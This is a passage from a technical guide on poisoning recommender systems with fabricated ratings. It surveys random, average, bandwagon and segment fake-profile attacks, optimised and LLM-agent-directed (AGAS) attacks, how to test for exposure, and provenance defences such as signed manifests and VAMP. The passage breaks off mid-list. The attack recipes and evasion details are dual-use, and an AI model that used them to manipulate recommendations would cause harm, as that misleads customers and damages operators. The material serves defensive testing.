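Researchers usually compare four ways of filling in a fabricated profile. All four give the target the top rating, but they differ in the other ratings and in what the attacker must know to choose them.

| Profile | What the attacker must know | Ratings of other items |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The overall mean and spread of ratings | Random values around the overall mean |
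| Average | The average rating of each item used | Random values around that item's own average |
| Bandwagon | Which items are popular | Top ratings for a few popular items, random values for the rest |
| Segment | Which items a particular group likes | Top ratings for those items, the lowest rating for the rest |

Random profiles take the least information to build and are the least effective. Their filler ratings are unrelated to Alice's taste, so any similarity is due to chance. If she shares 100 rated items with such a profile, the chance of a correlation above 0.1 is about one in six. A large batch will still contain some neighbours for her, but the rest won't affect her recommendations.

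An average profile gives higher ratings to items that people generally like, as most real users do, so it is moderately similar to many of them. Many sites display the average ratings needed to build such a profile, and an attacker doesn't need to know every item's average. *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems* (Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues, 2006) reports that average profiles can succeed with a small set of filler items, while random profiles usually have to rate every item in the catalogue.

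Bandwagon profiles include ratings for a few bestsellers, which receive a large share of all ratings. Alice has probably rated several of them, so a bandwagon profile needs far fewer ratings to overlap with hers than a profile of randomly selected items would. The attacker needs only a published bestseller list to choose them. Williams and colleagues found these profiles nearly as effective as average-attack profiles against user-based models.

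The segment profile targets one group of users instead of everyone. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues designed it for item-based models, against which the other three types work poorly. *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2005) gives the example of a children's fantasy writer, who would much rather reach Harry Potter fans than readers of gardening books.

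A rough calculation suggests why. Take profiles with ten ratings each, including a 5 for the target:

- In an average profile, the other nine ratings average 3.4, so the profile's mean is 3.56. The target lies 1.44 above it, and a fairly popular book with a rating of 3.8 lies 0.24 above it. The product is 0.35.
- A bandwagon profile gives three bestsellers a 5, and the other six ratings average 3.6. Its mean is 4.16, the target and the bestsellers each lie 0.84 above it, and the product is 0.71.
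- A segment profile gives three fantasy books a 5 and six unrelated books a 1. Its mean is only 2.6, the target and the fantasy books lie 2.4 above it, and the product is 5.76.

A genuine reader who rates one of two books 1.5 above their mean and the other 1.5 below it contributes −2.25. One segment profile more than offsets two such readers, but three bandwagon profiles don't quite offset one reader. The low ratings in the segment profile also make the target less similar to the unrelated books, because each of those pairs contributes −3.84.

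In a small example by Burke and colleagues, five fabricated profiles raised the target's similarity to Alice's favourite item from −0.78 to 0.77. The matrix had only seven genuine users besides Alice, and the attacker knew exactly what she liked, so the example shows how the attack works but is little help in estimating how many fabricated profiles a real shop could withstand.

Mobasher and colleagues regard two further attack types as impractical because they require so much knowledge. A sampling attack copies whole profiles of real users and adds the target item, and a favourite-item attack builds profiles from the items that one user likes best. Both require individual users' ratings, which outsiders can rarely see but anyone with read access to the rating store can. A team that tests only the four classic profiles may therefore underestimate the threat from an insider, or from someone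 with a stolen key that allows both reading and writing.

### False ratings in a real user's history

An attacker can also enter false ratings under an existing customer's ID. *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) calls the manipulation of regular users' data "profile pollution" and describes it as hard to do on a large scale, because it usually means exploiting a weakness in each victim's browser session. An attacker with direct write access doesn't face that obstacle.

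Adding a fabricated top rating for the target to Alice's own history may remove the target from her recommendations, because a top-N list usually leaves out items the user has already rated. Chen and colleagues exclude users who have rated the target from their hit ratio for the same reason. A shop that recommends repeat purchases, such as a grocer, may not apply this rule, so a false purchase in Alice's history could promote the product to her directly.

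The false row can still affect other people. Alice's genuine history now serves as the filler ratings, and it's more convincing than anything an attacker could invent. In a user-based model, the false rating counts towards the recommendations of everyone who already has her as a neighbour. An attacker who adds the row to 100 real customers may no longer be able to get the target recommended to them, but gains 100 profiles backed by real purchases.

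To make the target appear on Alice's own list, an attacker would instead add false ratings of similar items to her ratings. Item-based models are vulnerable to this, even though they resist fabricated profiles fairly well. In the gardening example, Alice's predicted rating of the target was 1.4. If the attacker adds a false 5 for a third book whose similarity to the target is 0.9, the prediction becomes (0.5 + 0.9 + 4.5) ÷ 1.9 = 3.11. This one false rating more than doubles the prediction without any change in the similarities between the books.

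In matrix factorisation, the false rows change Alice's factor. Suppose she has rated ten crime novels one star above the mean of 3, and each novel has a factor of 1. With λ at 1, her factor is 10 ÷ 11 = 0.91, and the predicted rating for a gardening book with a factor of −1 is 2.09. Five false top ratings for other gardening books with the same factor, each two stars above the mean, exactly cancel her genuine ratings. Her factor becomes 0 and the prediction rises to 3.00. For a customer with 200 genuine ratings of the same kind, the same five rows would raise the prediction only from 2.00 to 2.08. Customers with short histories are more vulnerable, as are books with few ratings, because they have fewer genuine ratings to outweigh the false ones.

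The effect on user-based models is less predictable. Suppose Alice has ten ratings with a mean of 3. Adding five false 5s raises her mean to 3.67, which adds 0.67 to every prediction but doesn't change the order of her list. The order changes only if the false ratings also change her neighbours or their weights.

An attacker can also edit the histories of people who have genuinely rated the target. Nguyen and colleagues describe attacks that add visits to other items for users already linked to the target. If the edits make those users appear to like several bestsellers, an item-based model may calculate that the target is similar to those bestsellers. The target gains no new ratings, so checking its ratings alone would not reveal the attack.

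Some systems train a separate model for each person, such as a news filter that learns which topics a reader likes from that reader's ratings. Fabricated profiles have no effect on these models, because other people's ratings never enter the training data. Edits to the reader's own ratings, however, have a large effect. For example, five false ratings added to ten genuine ones make up a third of the training data. In a shared store of 100,000 ratings, the same five would be about 0.005%.

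## Measuring how exposed a recommender is

Hand calculations show which way a fabricated rating moves a prediction, but a full-size model has too many users, items and factors to work through by hand. Researchers instead add fabricated profiles to a public dataset, retrain the model and count the genuine users who would now see the target item. An operator can run the same kind of test on its own data, using the published results to help choose what to test.

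### Crude profiles

Lam and Riedl ran an early test of this kind on a MovieLens extract with 7,463 users, 3,404 films and 999,799 ratings. They added 100 average profiles, each giving the top rating to all 22 target films. The attack raised the average number of target films in a user's top 40 from 0.57 to about 11.5 under the user-based model, an increase of 1,918%, and from 0.24 to about 0.52 under the item-based model, an increase of 117%.

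The attack was much larger than you would expect from its poisoning ratio. The hundred fabricated profiles made up only 1.3% of the users, but each rated every film, while the average genuine user had rated 134. The attack therefore added about 340,000 ratings and enlarged the dataset by a third. Anyone comparing or planning experiments needs to know the number of added ratings as well as the number of profiles.

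The results also depend on whether the tester measures predicted ratings or the lists recommended to users. Against the item-based model, 100 random profiles raised the target films' predicted ratings by only 0.07 of a star, yet the films appeared in users' top 40 more than three times as often as before. Average profiles raised the predicted ratings by 0.47 of a star but had a smaller effect on the lists. A tester who looked only at predicted ratings would therefore have dismissed the random profiles as the weaker attack.

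### Letting a computer choose the profiles

Lam and Riedl's profiles followed a fixed recipe. An attacker who knows more about the model can search for the profiles that work best against it, which turns poisoning into a problem with two levels:

choose P to maximise HR(θ\*), where θ\* is the θ that minimises L(D + P, θ)

D is the set of genuine ratings, P the set of fabricated ones, θ the model's parameters, L the training error and HR the target's hit ratio. In the inner level, the operator trains the model as usual. In the outer level, the attacker chooses the fabricated ratings, within limits on the number of profiles and on the ratings in each.

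The two levels make the problem hard because the attacker can't score a set of profiles without working out how training on them would change the model. There are also far too many sets to try. A single profile with ten ratings on a five-point scale has almost ten million possible combinations, even before the attacker chooses which items to rate.

Most methods therefore follow a slope. In the one-factor model from the previous section, raising a single fabricated rating by one star moves the target's factor by

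u ÷ (λ + Σuᵢ²)

where u is the fabricated user's factor and the sum covers everyone who rated the item. With λ and all the users' factors at 1, the target moves by 1 ÷ 6 = 0.17 if it has four genuine ratings and one fabricated one. A program can calculate such slopes for every fabricated rating, adjust each a little in the direction that helps the target, retrain and repeat.

Li and colleagues derived these slopes for two kinds of factorisation model in 2016. On MovieLens data, their fake profiles raised the target's predicted rating more than randomly filled profiles did. They assumed an attacker who knows the algorithm, its settings and all the genuine ratings. They chose this worst case because an attacker might learn such details from an insider.

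They maximised the target's average predicted rating, which can rise without putting the item on anybody's list. In *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018), Fang, Gong and colleagues stated the goal as the hit ratio itself, then optimised an approximation to it. They attacked a recommender that treats ratings as links in a network of users and items. It follows links at random from a user and ranks items for that user by how often it reaches them.

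Each fabricated profile in these experiments rated the target and ten other items. The table shows the share of genuine users whose top ten recommendations included the target, averaged over ten targets with at most five ratings each.

| Fabricated profiles, as a share of users | MovieLens, random profiles | MovieLens, optimised | Amazon Instant Video, random profiles | Amazon Instant Video, optimised |
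|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0% | 0.42% | 3.17% | 5.76% |
| 3% | 0% | 1.04% | 13.23% | 17.27% |
| 5% | 0% | 1.31% | 25.00% | 28.45% |

The dataset affected the results more than the attack method did. At a ratio of 1%, optimised profiles reached about 290 of the 5,073 Amazon users but only four of the 943 MovieLens users. The Amazon attack used about 51 profiles with 11 ratings each, which added some 560 ratings to a dataset of 48,843. Fang and colleagues suspect that the Amazon data is easier to attack because it's sparser. The average Amazon video had fewer than five ratings, while the average MovieLens film had 59.

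On the Amazon data, testing only random profiles would have given a defender a fair idea of the danger, especially at the larger budgets. On MovieLens, the same test would have given zero at every budget, even though optimised profiles succeeded. A simple test can therefore reveal a problem, but a defender who finds nothing should run a harder test.

Fang and colleagues summarise the Amazon result at 1% as an increase of about 580 times. The hit ratio started at 0.01%, or half a user per target, so almost any success would have produced an enormous multiple, and counts of people are easier to interpret.

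The profiles that Fang and colleagues optimised on the network recommender also promoted the target when tested on matrix factorisation. Fang, Gong and Liu later attacked matrix factorisation directly. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) presents a faster way to find the users who matter most for a given target, and reports better results than earlier attacks.

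### Attacks with ten profiles or fewer

According to Mao and colleagues, earlier attacks typically needed fabricated profiles equal to more than 1% of a platform's users. Their IndirectAD attack needs fewer because it promotes the target item through a second item. Suppose an attacker wants to show a gardening book to people who read crime novels. The fabricated profiles promote a thriller that these readers would readily accept, and also include the gardening book. Training then places the two books close together, so when the thriller rises in the recommendations, the gardening book rises too.

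Mao and colleagues tested the attack on Amazon Books, a dataset with 21,965 users, 20,679 books and 172,066 interactions. The target began with a hit ratio of zero. After the attack, HR@20 was 1.14% at a poisoning ratio of 0.1% and 0.38% at a ratio of 0.05%. An earlier attack at the same poisoning ratios left it at zero.

These percentages represent very few people. The two attacks used ten and five fabricated profiles, and the hit ratios refer to a group of users with similar tastes. The paper doesn't give the group's size, but all its main results for this dataset are whole multiples of 0.0952%, or one in 1,050. If the group had 1,050 members, the first attack reached 12 of them and the second reached four, or about one reader per fabricated profile.

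The researchers also calculated the budgets as a percentage of only half of the users, because they kept the other half out of the attacker's data. Ten profiles are 0.05% of all 21,965 users, rather than 0.1%. The attack may therefore be slightly more efficient than the headline figure implies, although it reached the same number of readers.

With counts this small, random variation between training runs can look like the effect of an attack. Most training programs start from random values and shuffle the data, so two runs on identical ratings produce slightly different lists. In Mao and colleagues' results for MovieLens 1M, one model shows the target to 6.41% of the group in one test without fabricated profiles and 7.04% in another. The attack raised those figures by 0.32 and 0.21 percentage points, both less than the difference between the two tests without fabricated profiles.

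A later experiment in the same paper repeats the comparison with Amazon Books, a matrix factorisation model and randomly chosen users. This time Mao and colleagues report the variation between runs. With ten profiles, IndirectAD reached 0.74% of users and the older attack 0.31%, a clear difference and fairly strong evidence of an effect. With five profiles, the figures were 0.19% and 0.15%, each with a margin of 0.03 to 0.05 percentage points. The two attacks may have done equally well, so the evidence that IndirectAD beats older methods with five profiles is weak.

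Its results on models unfamiliar to the attacker deserve more attention from defenders. The attacker optimised the fake profiles on their own matrix factorisation model. Ten of these profiles then reached 0.76% of the Amazon Books group, about eight people, on each of two neural networks with quite different designs. Mao and colleagues attribute this to all three models learning from the same patterns of items that occur together. If they are right, keeping the algorithm secret gives an operator only limited protection.

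Item popularity had a less predictable effect than Lam and Riedl's work suggests. In a test on randomly chosen Amazon Books users, ten fake profiles raised the hit ratio of items in the top 5% by popularity from 0.67% to 0.97%. Items between the 75th and 95th percentiles rose from zero to 0.40%, and those in the bottom half rose from zero to only 0.15%. Fabricated ratings can easily outweigh an obscure item's genuine ones, but the item starts far below the top 20, while a moderately popular item may need only a small boost to get there.

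### Attacks directed by language models

An attacker who uses optimisation must first obtain data and train a substitute model. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) replaces this work with a group of language-model agents called AGAS. Each agent runs one fake account, and a coordinating agent directs the group. After every round, the coordinator examines the recommendations shown to the group's own accounts and revises the plan.

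On the 943-user MovieLens dataset with a matrix factorisation model, AGAS raised an unpopular target's HR@10 from 0.18% to 4.0%. The best earlier attack reached 1.36% and random profiles 0.41%. If the test covered every user, those rates correspond to about 38, 13 and 4 people. On Amazon reviews, AGAS raised the hit ratio from 0.04% to 1.61%. The paper doesn't give the number of fake accounts with its main results, although a separate experiment varied it from 0.5% to 3% of users. This makes AGAS hard to compare with IndirectAD, which used far fewer fake accounts.

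The attack needed only about 24 minutes and some tens of thousands of tokens, the short pieces of text by which language models are billed, to bring the target into the top ten. It didn't depend on the strongest models. HR@10 was 4.15% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.24% with Gemma 2 2B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. An operator therefore can't assume that only specialists will attempt an optimised attack.

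The speed of an attack on a live service would depend on the operator's training schedule. AGAS worked in up to 18 rounds and relied on seeing how the recommendations changed between them. If the model trains once a week and doesn't use new data in between, 18 rounds of useful feedback would take more than four months. If the recommender reacts to new ratings within minutes, the agents would see each round's effect almost immediately.

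### How far the results carry over

Most of these figures come from datasets with between 943 and 22,000 users. A commercial service may have millions, and these experiments don't show whether 1,000 fake profiles among 2.2 million users would work as well as ten among 22,000. The datasets are a closer match for a small shop or a newly launched service, but they leave out some of the most vulnerable cases. For example, Mao and colleagues removed every user and item with fewer than five interactions, so their tests contain no newly listed products.

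The researchers also trained their final models offline, building one poisoned dataset, training a model on it from scratch and measuring the resulting recommendation lists. A live service keeps collecting genuine ratings, which may dilute the false ones. It may also apply rules after the model ranks the items, such as hiding out-of-stock books or limiting how many titles by one author appear together. These rules can make the target more or less likely to appear.

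Mao and colleagues caution that they didn't test their attack against a real platform's defences, such as bot detection, checks on the timing of ratings and the cost of opening accounts. The published results therefore probably overstate the danger from an outsider who has to use the rating form. The missing tests matter much less for an attacker who can upload a file and so never has to register an account. None of these experiments tested false ratings in real customers' histories either.

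The experiments therefore show that a small number of profiles can be enough on some datasets, but an operator can't infer from them how many would be enough on its own dataset. Results on Fang and colleagues' two datasets differed more than tenfold at the same poisoning ratio, which is reason enough for an operator to measure the number directly.

### Testing an isolated copy

The copy needs its own storage and credentials and must not be connected to the production system, so that the false ratings and poisoned model can't reach customers. It should use the same training code, settings and display rules as the live service. The ratings can be a recent snapshot with customers' names and IDs replaced. The tester gives every fabricated profile a recognisable ID and deletes the poisoned data and models after the test.

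The tester first measures how much the results vary by chance, training the model at least five times on the unaltered ratings, with a different random starting point each time, and recording how many users see each target. If all the runs give identical lists, the training process has no random element, and each later test needs only one run. Otherwise, the spread between these runs shows how large a change must be to count as more than random variation.

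The tester next needs to choose target items. Mao and colleagues' four popularity groups are a convenient starting point: the top 5% of items, those between the 75th and 95th percentiles, those between the 50th and 75th, and the bottom half. A fifth group should contain invented items with no ratings, to represent new products. Ten targets in each group would match the number over which Fang and colleagues averaged. The tester should pick them at random before seeing any results, since choosing the items that moved most would exaggerate the danger.

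The budget depends on what each kind of access permits between two training runs. For the rating form, it's the number of accounts and ratings that one determined person could get past the site's limits. For an event API, the tester can calculate it from the rate limit. With a key that allows ten calls a minute and ten events per call, an attacker can send just over a million ratings in a week. For a bulk upload, a sensible budget is the largest batch that wouldn't attract attention. The tester should also try adding ratings to existing users' histories.

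The classic profile types are enough for a first round, along with copied profiles if the person or key in question can read the ratings. If these have no effect, the tester should ask somebody with machine-learning experience to optimise profiles against the isolated model. Fang and colleagues' MovieLens results show that a model can be vulnerable to optimised profiles even when random ones have no effect.

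The tester then adds the fabricated profiles for one target, retrains from scratch as many times as in the clean test, and counts the genuine users who see the target, leaving out anyone who has already rated it. Including the fabricated users would inflate the count. Breaking the result down by customer group is useful because an attack aimed at fantasy readers may affect a tenth of them and hardly change the total.

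The whole test should run twice, first with the operator's checks on incoming data switched off and then with them on. The first round measures how easily false ratings sway the model, and the second shows whether those ratings would have reached it. If a model fails the first round and passes the second, its protection depends entirely on the checks, and the operator needs to know this before anyone relaxes them.

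### Deciding what counts as a failure

None of the experiments above defines a pass mark, so an operator has to set its own. Under one workable rule, a target fails if both every poisoned run shows it to more people than any clean run did and the average increase exceeds a limit the business chose in advance.

The first condition guards against noise. Suppose the attack has no effect and the tester makes five clean and five poisoned runs. The five highest results are then equally likely to come from any of 252 sets of five runs, only one of which contains all the poisoned runs. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 1 in 252, or 0.4%. With three runs of each kind it would be 1 in 20, which is too high for a test that covers 50 targets.

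The second condition keeps the operator from spending money on effects that are real but trivial. The limit should reflect what a place on the list is worth. A shop that sells cheap paperbacks might tolerate an attack that reaches 0.5% of its customers, while a service that recommends medicines or investments might tolerate none.

The following example is invented. A bookshop has 20,000 customers and 400,000 ratings, and its model shows each customer ten books. The shop sets its limit at an average increase of 100 customers seeing a target, or 0.5% of all customers. It tests two budgets: 20 profiles, the most that one person could create through the rating form in a week, and 200 profiles, which could go unnoticed in a bulk upload. Each profile has 30 ratings. The table gives the average number of customers who see each target over five runs, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

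| Target | Clean | 20 profiles | 200 profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestseller, 2,000 ratings | 1,870 (1,810–1,930) | 1,880 (1,820–1,950) | 1,960 (1,900–2,020) |
| Mid-range book, 60 ratings | 75 (62–91) | 88 (70–104) | 640 (590–700) |
| Obscure book, 6 ratings | 1 (0–3) | 46 (31–60) | 1,150 (1,020–1,290) |

The bestseller passes at both budgets. Even with 200 profiles, one run shows it to 1,900 people, fewer than the highest clean run, and the average gain of 90 is below the limit. The mid-range book passes with 20 profiles, because its gain of 13 could easily be noise, but fails with 200.

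With 20 profiles, the obscure book clearly reaches more people, since even the lowest poisoned run has ten times the reach of the highest clean one. But the gain is 45 people, so the recommender passes under the shop's rule. The shop should still record the result, because the recommender would fail if somebody could open 100 accounts instead of 20. With 200 profiles, the book reaches 1,150 people and the recommender fails by a wide margin.

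In this example, the rating form's limits are working, and the bulk upload needs attention first. The shop could repeat the test with budgets between 20 and 200 profiles to find where the attack starts to succeed. If it first succeeds for the obscure book at 40 profiles, then 40 unexplained new customers in one upload are worth investigating, even though that is only 0.2% of the customer base.

### Why accuracy is a poor alarm

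The earlier calculation for MovieLens showed that a push attack barely changes the mean absolute error, and Lam and Riedl's experiments had similar results. Their push attacks raised the error by at most 0.019, and the attack that did so made the target films appear about 20 times as often in the top 40. Against the item-based model, the largest rise was 0.010.

Lam and Riedl were undecided about the value of this measure. They note that some of the rises were as large as the differences researchers consider significant when comparing algorithms, and that a sharp change might reveal a crude attack. But their attack was unusually visible because its 22 target films included some very popular titles and held about 10,000 of the genuine ratings, or 1% of the total. If the prediction for each of those ratings became 1.3 stars worse, which was the average shift, the mean absolute error would rise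 by 0.013. The same calculation gives a rise of only 0.00006 for an attack on just one of the targets, a film with 48 ratings.

Measures based on top-N lists do little better. In a common one, the evaluator hides an item that each user liked and checks whether the model puts it on that user's list. AGAS left this measure close to its level without the attack, because a pushed item displaces only one other item from each list, usually the one at the bottom. In the bookshop, the attack with 200 profiles changes about 1,150 lists. If the hidden item was last on 1% of them, about 12 customers lose it from their lists, and the measure falls by 0.06 percentage points.

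An attacker can also deliberately keep accuracy steady. Li and colleagues describe an objective for optimising fake profiles that rewards the target's rise and subtracts a penalty for every other prediction that changes.

Counting how many lists each item appears on is much more sensitive. Before a new model goes live, the operator can compare its counts with the old model's across the whole catalogue, without knowing which item an attacker might choose. In the bookshop, the obscure book would jump from one list to 1,150. Some books rise that fast because they have won a prize or appeared on television, so somebody still has to check where the new ratings came from.

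## Checking where uploaded ratings came from

If an obscure book suddenly appears on 1,150 lists, the operator can find the ratings behind the rise, but a fabricated 5 looks exactly like a genuine one. The two differ only in how they reached the rating store. A customer entered the genuine rating on the website, while somebody typed the fabricated one into an upload file. A provenance check examines each rating's history before the model learns from it, using provenance records, which are protected notes on where the rating came from, when it arrived and what has happened to it since.

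The check has six steps, in this order:

1. Authenticate the person or program that sends the ratings.
2. Record the origin of each rating.
3. Compute a hash, a kind of fingerprint, for the file or for each part of it.
4. Sign the list of hashes with a key kept outside the rating store.
5. Verify the signature and the hashes immediately before training.
6. Refuse to train on anything that fails.

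### Integrity, authenticity and truth

Data have integrity if they haven't changed since a particular moment, and they are authentic if they come from the stated source. Neither property guarantees that a rating is true, meaning that it reflects somebody's real opinion. Suppose the dataset contains a 5 from Ana for a gardening book. If Ana gave the book a 2 and someone edited the file, the rating has lost its integrity. If an employee of a partner company invented the rating and labelled it as Ana's, it isn't authentic. If a publisher paid Ana to enter a 5 that she didn't believe the book deserved, the rating has integrity and is authentic, but it isn't true.

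Hashes and signatures can show only that data is unaltered and where it came from. *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint guide by the NSA, CISA, FBI and partner agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, notes that signed metadata for images and other media supplies context but doesn't show whether the content is "true". A website signs a rating from a fake account just as it signs any other, so an operator needs separate defences against false ratings from working accounts.

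Provenance checks are still worth having, because push attacks are hard to detect by other means. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls targeted poisoning attacks like these "notoriously challenging to defend against". It suggests that developers reduce the risk with access controls, data cleaning and proof of a dataset's origin and integrity. Statistical detectors flag some honest data and miss some false data, whereas a hash comparison gives a definite match or mismatch.

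### Recording the origin of a rating

Every sender needs its own credential, whether it's the website, a partner, a pipeline job or an administrator. If three programs share one key, the operator can't tell which of them delivered a bad batch. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) lists audit trails among the standard security measures for this reason. A record of who handled which data lets the defender identify a malicious user after an attack and withdraw that user's privileges.

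The server that receives the ratings should write the provenance record, since an attacker who can fill it in will simply enter "website". A useful record has at least these fields:

| Field | Example | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Event ID | A long random number | The rating service, when it accepts the rating |
| Source | Website, or partner B | The credential that the sender used |
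| User | Ana's customer number | The login session |
| Time received | 6 October, 14:02:11 | The server's own clock |
| Upload batch | Partner B, file 212 | The receiving server |
| Changes | Converted from a ten-point scale | The pipeline job that made the change |

The time when the server receives a rating matters even if the rating already has a timestamp, because an attacker who can choose the timestamps may spread them over several years. The server's records would still show that the false ratings all arrived within an hour.

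These records belong in a separate table that uploaders can't write to, linked to each rating by event ID. NSA, CISA, FBI and partners warn that altered metadata puts an AI system at risk just as altered data does, and they advise operators to check that the metadata are complete and consistent before training. A hundred ratings with no source would fail this check, as would ratings marked "website" with timestamps from when the website was down for maintenance.

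A data segment is all the ratings that share a value in one field, such as the same upload batch. An operator who suspects a segment can remove all of it, or retrain the model without it to see what changes.

Signatures can't show whether ratings that arrived before the records began are genuine. A shop that signs its existing ratings today can detect later changes, but any false ratings already there become part of the signed data. If the shop has 400,000 ratings and records for only the last 100,000, it should mark the other 300,000 as being of unknown origin. Old backups can help check these if the suspected attacker had no access to the backups. A rating dated 2022 that is missing from a complete backup made in 2023 needs an explanation. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) mentions using an AI model to infer missing provenance, but warns that the model may invent an origin or confirm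 what the investigator already believes. A shop that tries this should keep the guesses separate from the recorded facts.

### Why a hash needs a signature

A service might export 1,000,000 ratings to a storage bucket every night. An attacker who has stolen a key to the bucket adds 300 rows, with ten ratings from each of 30 invented customers. The file grows by 0.03% and its format is correct, so the import accepts it.

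A hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one rating in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. If the rating service computes the hash before it uploads the file, and the training job computes it again before reading the file, the 300 extra rows make the two hashes differ.

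This check works only if the attacker can't replace the first hash. Many teams would store that hash in a text file next to the ratings, but the stolen key gives write access to both files. The attacker can then hash the enlarged ratings file and overwrite the old hash, so the check passes. A hash stored in the same writable bucket therefore detects damaged transfers and accidental edits, but not tampering by this attacker.

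A digital signature lets the training job check that a dataset came from the rating service. The service uses a private key to sign a manifest, a list of hashes and metadata that ties the dataset to its creator and contents. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce one. The attacker can still put a new manifest in the bucket, but can't sign it as the rating service, so the training job rejects it.

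Several details decide whether the check works in practice:

- The training job must get the public key from somewhere other than the bucket. Otherwise the attacker can replace it along with the manifest.
- A missing manifest must count as a failure, or the attacker can simply delete it.
- The manifest must list every file, and the job must refuse any others. Otherwise an attacker can add a file to the import folder without changing the hash of any existing one.
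- The manifest needs a date and a serial number. Last month's file still has a valid signature, and an attacker could put it back to restore ratings that the operator has since removed.

An attacker who steals the private key can sign anything. The operator can make theft harder by keeping the key in a hardware device or a key-management service that signs on request and never releases the key. Someone who takes over the export program can still request signatures without stealing the key, but a log of signing requests can help detect this. A service that exports once a night should produce seven signatures a week, so an eighth is worth investigating.

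### VAMP

Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, built these parts into a system for machine learning called VAMP. They adapted it at Microsoft from an earlier system for authenticating images, video and audio. VAMP covers the training data, the training software and the finished model, so verification should also fail if an attacker alters the training program instead of the ratings. They observed that training data rarely came with anything stronger than an MD5 hash on a website. MD5 is an old hash function, and people can now construct two different files with the same MD5 hash.

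Under VAMP, the creator of a dataset computes its hashes, lists them in a manifest and signs the manifest. A certificate from a recognised authority links the signing key to a named person or organisation. The trainer verifies the signature, recomputes the hashes from the data and trains only if they match those in the manifest. The manifest can be stored in a separate file from the data, so existing training code can still read the ratings.

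For a small dataset, VAMP computes one hash of the whole file. It divides a large one into fixed-length chunks and hashes each separately, so several processors can share the work. Chunks can also help locate a change. If each of the million rows in the nightly file takes 40 bytes, the file divides into 40 chunks of a million bytes each. An attacker who overwrites 300 neighbouring rows without changing their length alters one or two chunks, so the defender has at most 50,000 rows to examine. But if the attacker inserts 300 rows at the top, everything below them moves and all 40 hashes fail, which shows that the file has changed but not where.

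A Merkle tree allows a finer check, covering individual records. The program hashes each row, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. Altering any row changes the root. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) applies this to labelled sound recordings, with a training program that checks the root before loading any data and stops if the root has changed. The tree also lets an auditor verify that a particular record belongs to the signed dataset without having all the other records. For 1,000,000 ratings, the auditor needs that row and about 20 hashes.

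VAMP can also enter each manifest, or its hash, in a ledger, a shared record that nobody can rewrite. The ledger issues a receipt, which lets a trainer confirm the entry without searching the ledger. The ledger's main benefit over a signature alone is that it reliably records the order of events. As Stokes and colleagues explain in a later version of the paper, a signer's clock may be deliberately wrong. Suppose a thief steals the signing key on Thursday and signs a false manifest dated Monday. The signature is valid and the date is earlier than the theft, but the ledger shows that the manifest arrived afterward. The operator can then keep trusting the manifests entered before Thursday instead of discarding everything the key signed.

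Ratings usually go through processing between the website and training. A pipeline job may remove duplicates, convert scales and merge a partner's file, and each change produces a new hash. VAMP handles this with manifests that point to their sources' manifests. The job verifies its inputs, makes its changes and signs the result. An investigator can follow the pointers from a trained model to the merged file, and then to the shop's and the partner's exports.

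VAMP's threat model assumes that the operating systems, the VAMP service, its database, its software tools, the ledger and the certificate authorities are all secure. Stokes and colleagues consider this reasonable because they designed VAMP mainly for security. It's a large assumption for a company whose attacker may be an employee or already control a pipeline job. If the false rows enter before the export program signs the file, VAMP will certify all 1,000,300 ratings, including the false ones. The paper describes a working web service but doesn't report testing it against an attacker, so the evidence for VAMP's security comes from its design.

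### Official guidance and newer systems

By 2025, NSA, CISA, FBI and partners were recommending much the same measures. They advise organisations to hash their datasets, sign the original version and have each later revision signed by the person who made it. They also recommend a signed, append-only ledger of changes, so that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data". They advise using signatures that resist future quantum computers, but for a file that a shop checks and uses the same night, this seems less urgent than keeping the signing key out of the storage bucket.

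The guidance is voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages federal agencies, defence suppliers and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. A bookshop could adopt most of the advice without much trouble, although it belongs to none of these groups.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to counter them, has had an entry called "Maintain AI Dataset Provenance" since March 2025. The entry, revised in July 2026, calls for a detailed history of each dataset, including its source and a complete record of modifications. It is two sentences long and doesn't mention hashes or signatures. A team could follow it fully by keeping the history in a spreadsheet that an attacker can edit, so anyone judging a system's security should ask both whether the team keeps a history and how it protects it.

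Recent work tries to add signed provenance to tools developers already use. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) builds on in-toto, a format for signed statements about how software was produced, and Sigstore, a signing service. The statement records the versions and hashes of the training data, the rules for sampling it, the code, the settings and the times of the run, and links them to the hash of the finished model. If a shop discovers false ratings in a data file, it can look up which models were trained on that file.

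*TAIBOM* (2025) also addresses the link between data and models. Two common formats for listing software components, SPDX and CycloneDX, can already store hashes. But according to *TAIBOM*, SPDX has no structured way to record versions of a dataset, and CycloneDX has no systematic way to tie a dataset to a particular model. *TAIBOM* offers signed declarations of training datasets instead. This comparison comes from the designers of a competing system, but its point is easy to accept, since a hash of one file doesn't show which file came before it or which model used it.

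### Matching rows to the event log

None of these signatures helps if the false rows are already in the file when the rating service signs it. For example, an attacker who has altered the export program can add the 300 rows before the program computes the hash. The signature then shows only that the file hasn't changed since the export, so the shop needs another way to check that the export was correct.

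The simplest test is to compare the number of ratings in the file with the number the rating service accepted. If the service accepted 1,000,000 and the file contains 1,000,300, something is wrong. But an attacker can keep the count at 1,000,000 by overwriting 300 genuine rows instead of adding new ones. Comparing the file's size or average rating would hardly help either, because overwriting 300 rows in a million barely changes the size and shifts the average by at most 0.0012 of a star.

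The shop therefore has to match the rows themselves to the rating service's event log, a list of every rating that the service accepted. A matching program reads the log directly, rather than through the export program, and sorts both lists by event ID. It then looks for four kinds of mismatch:

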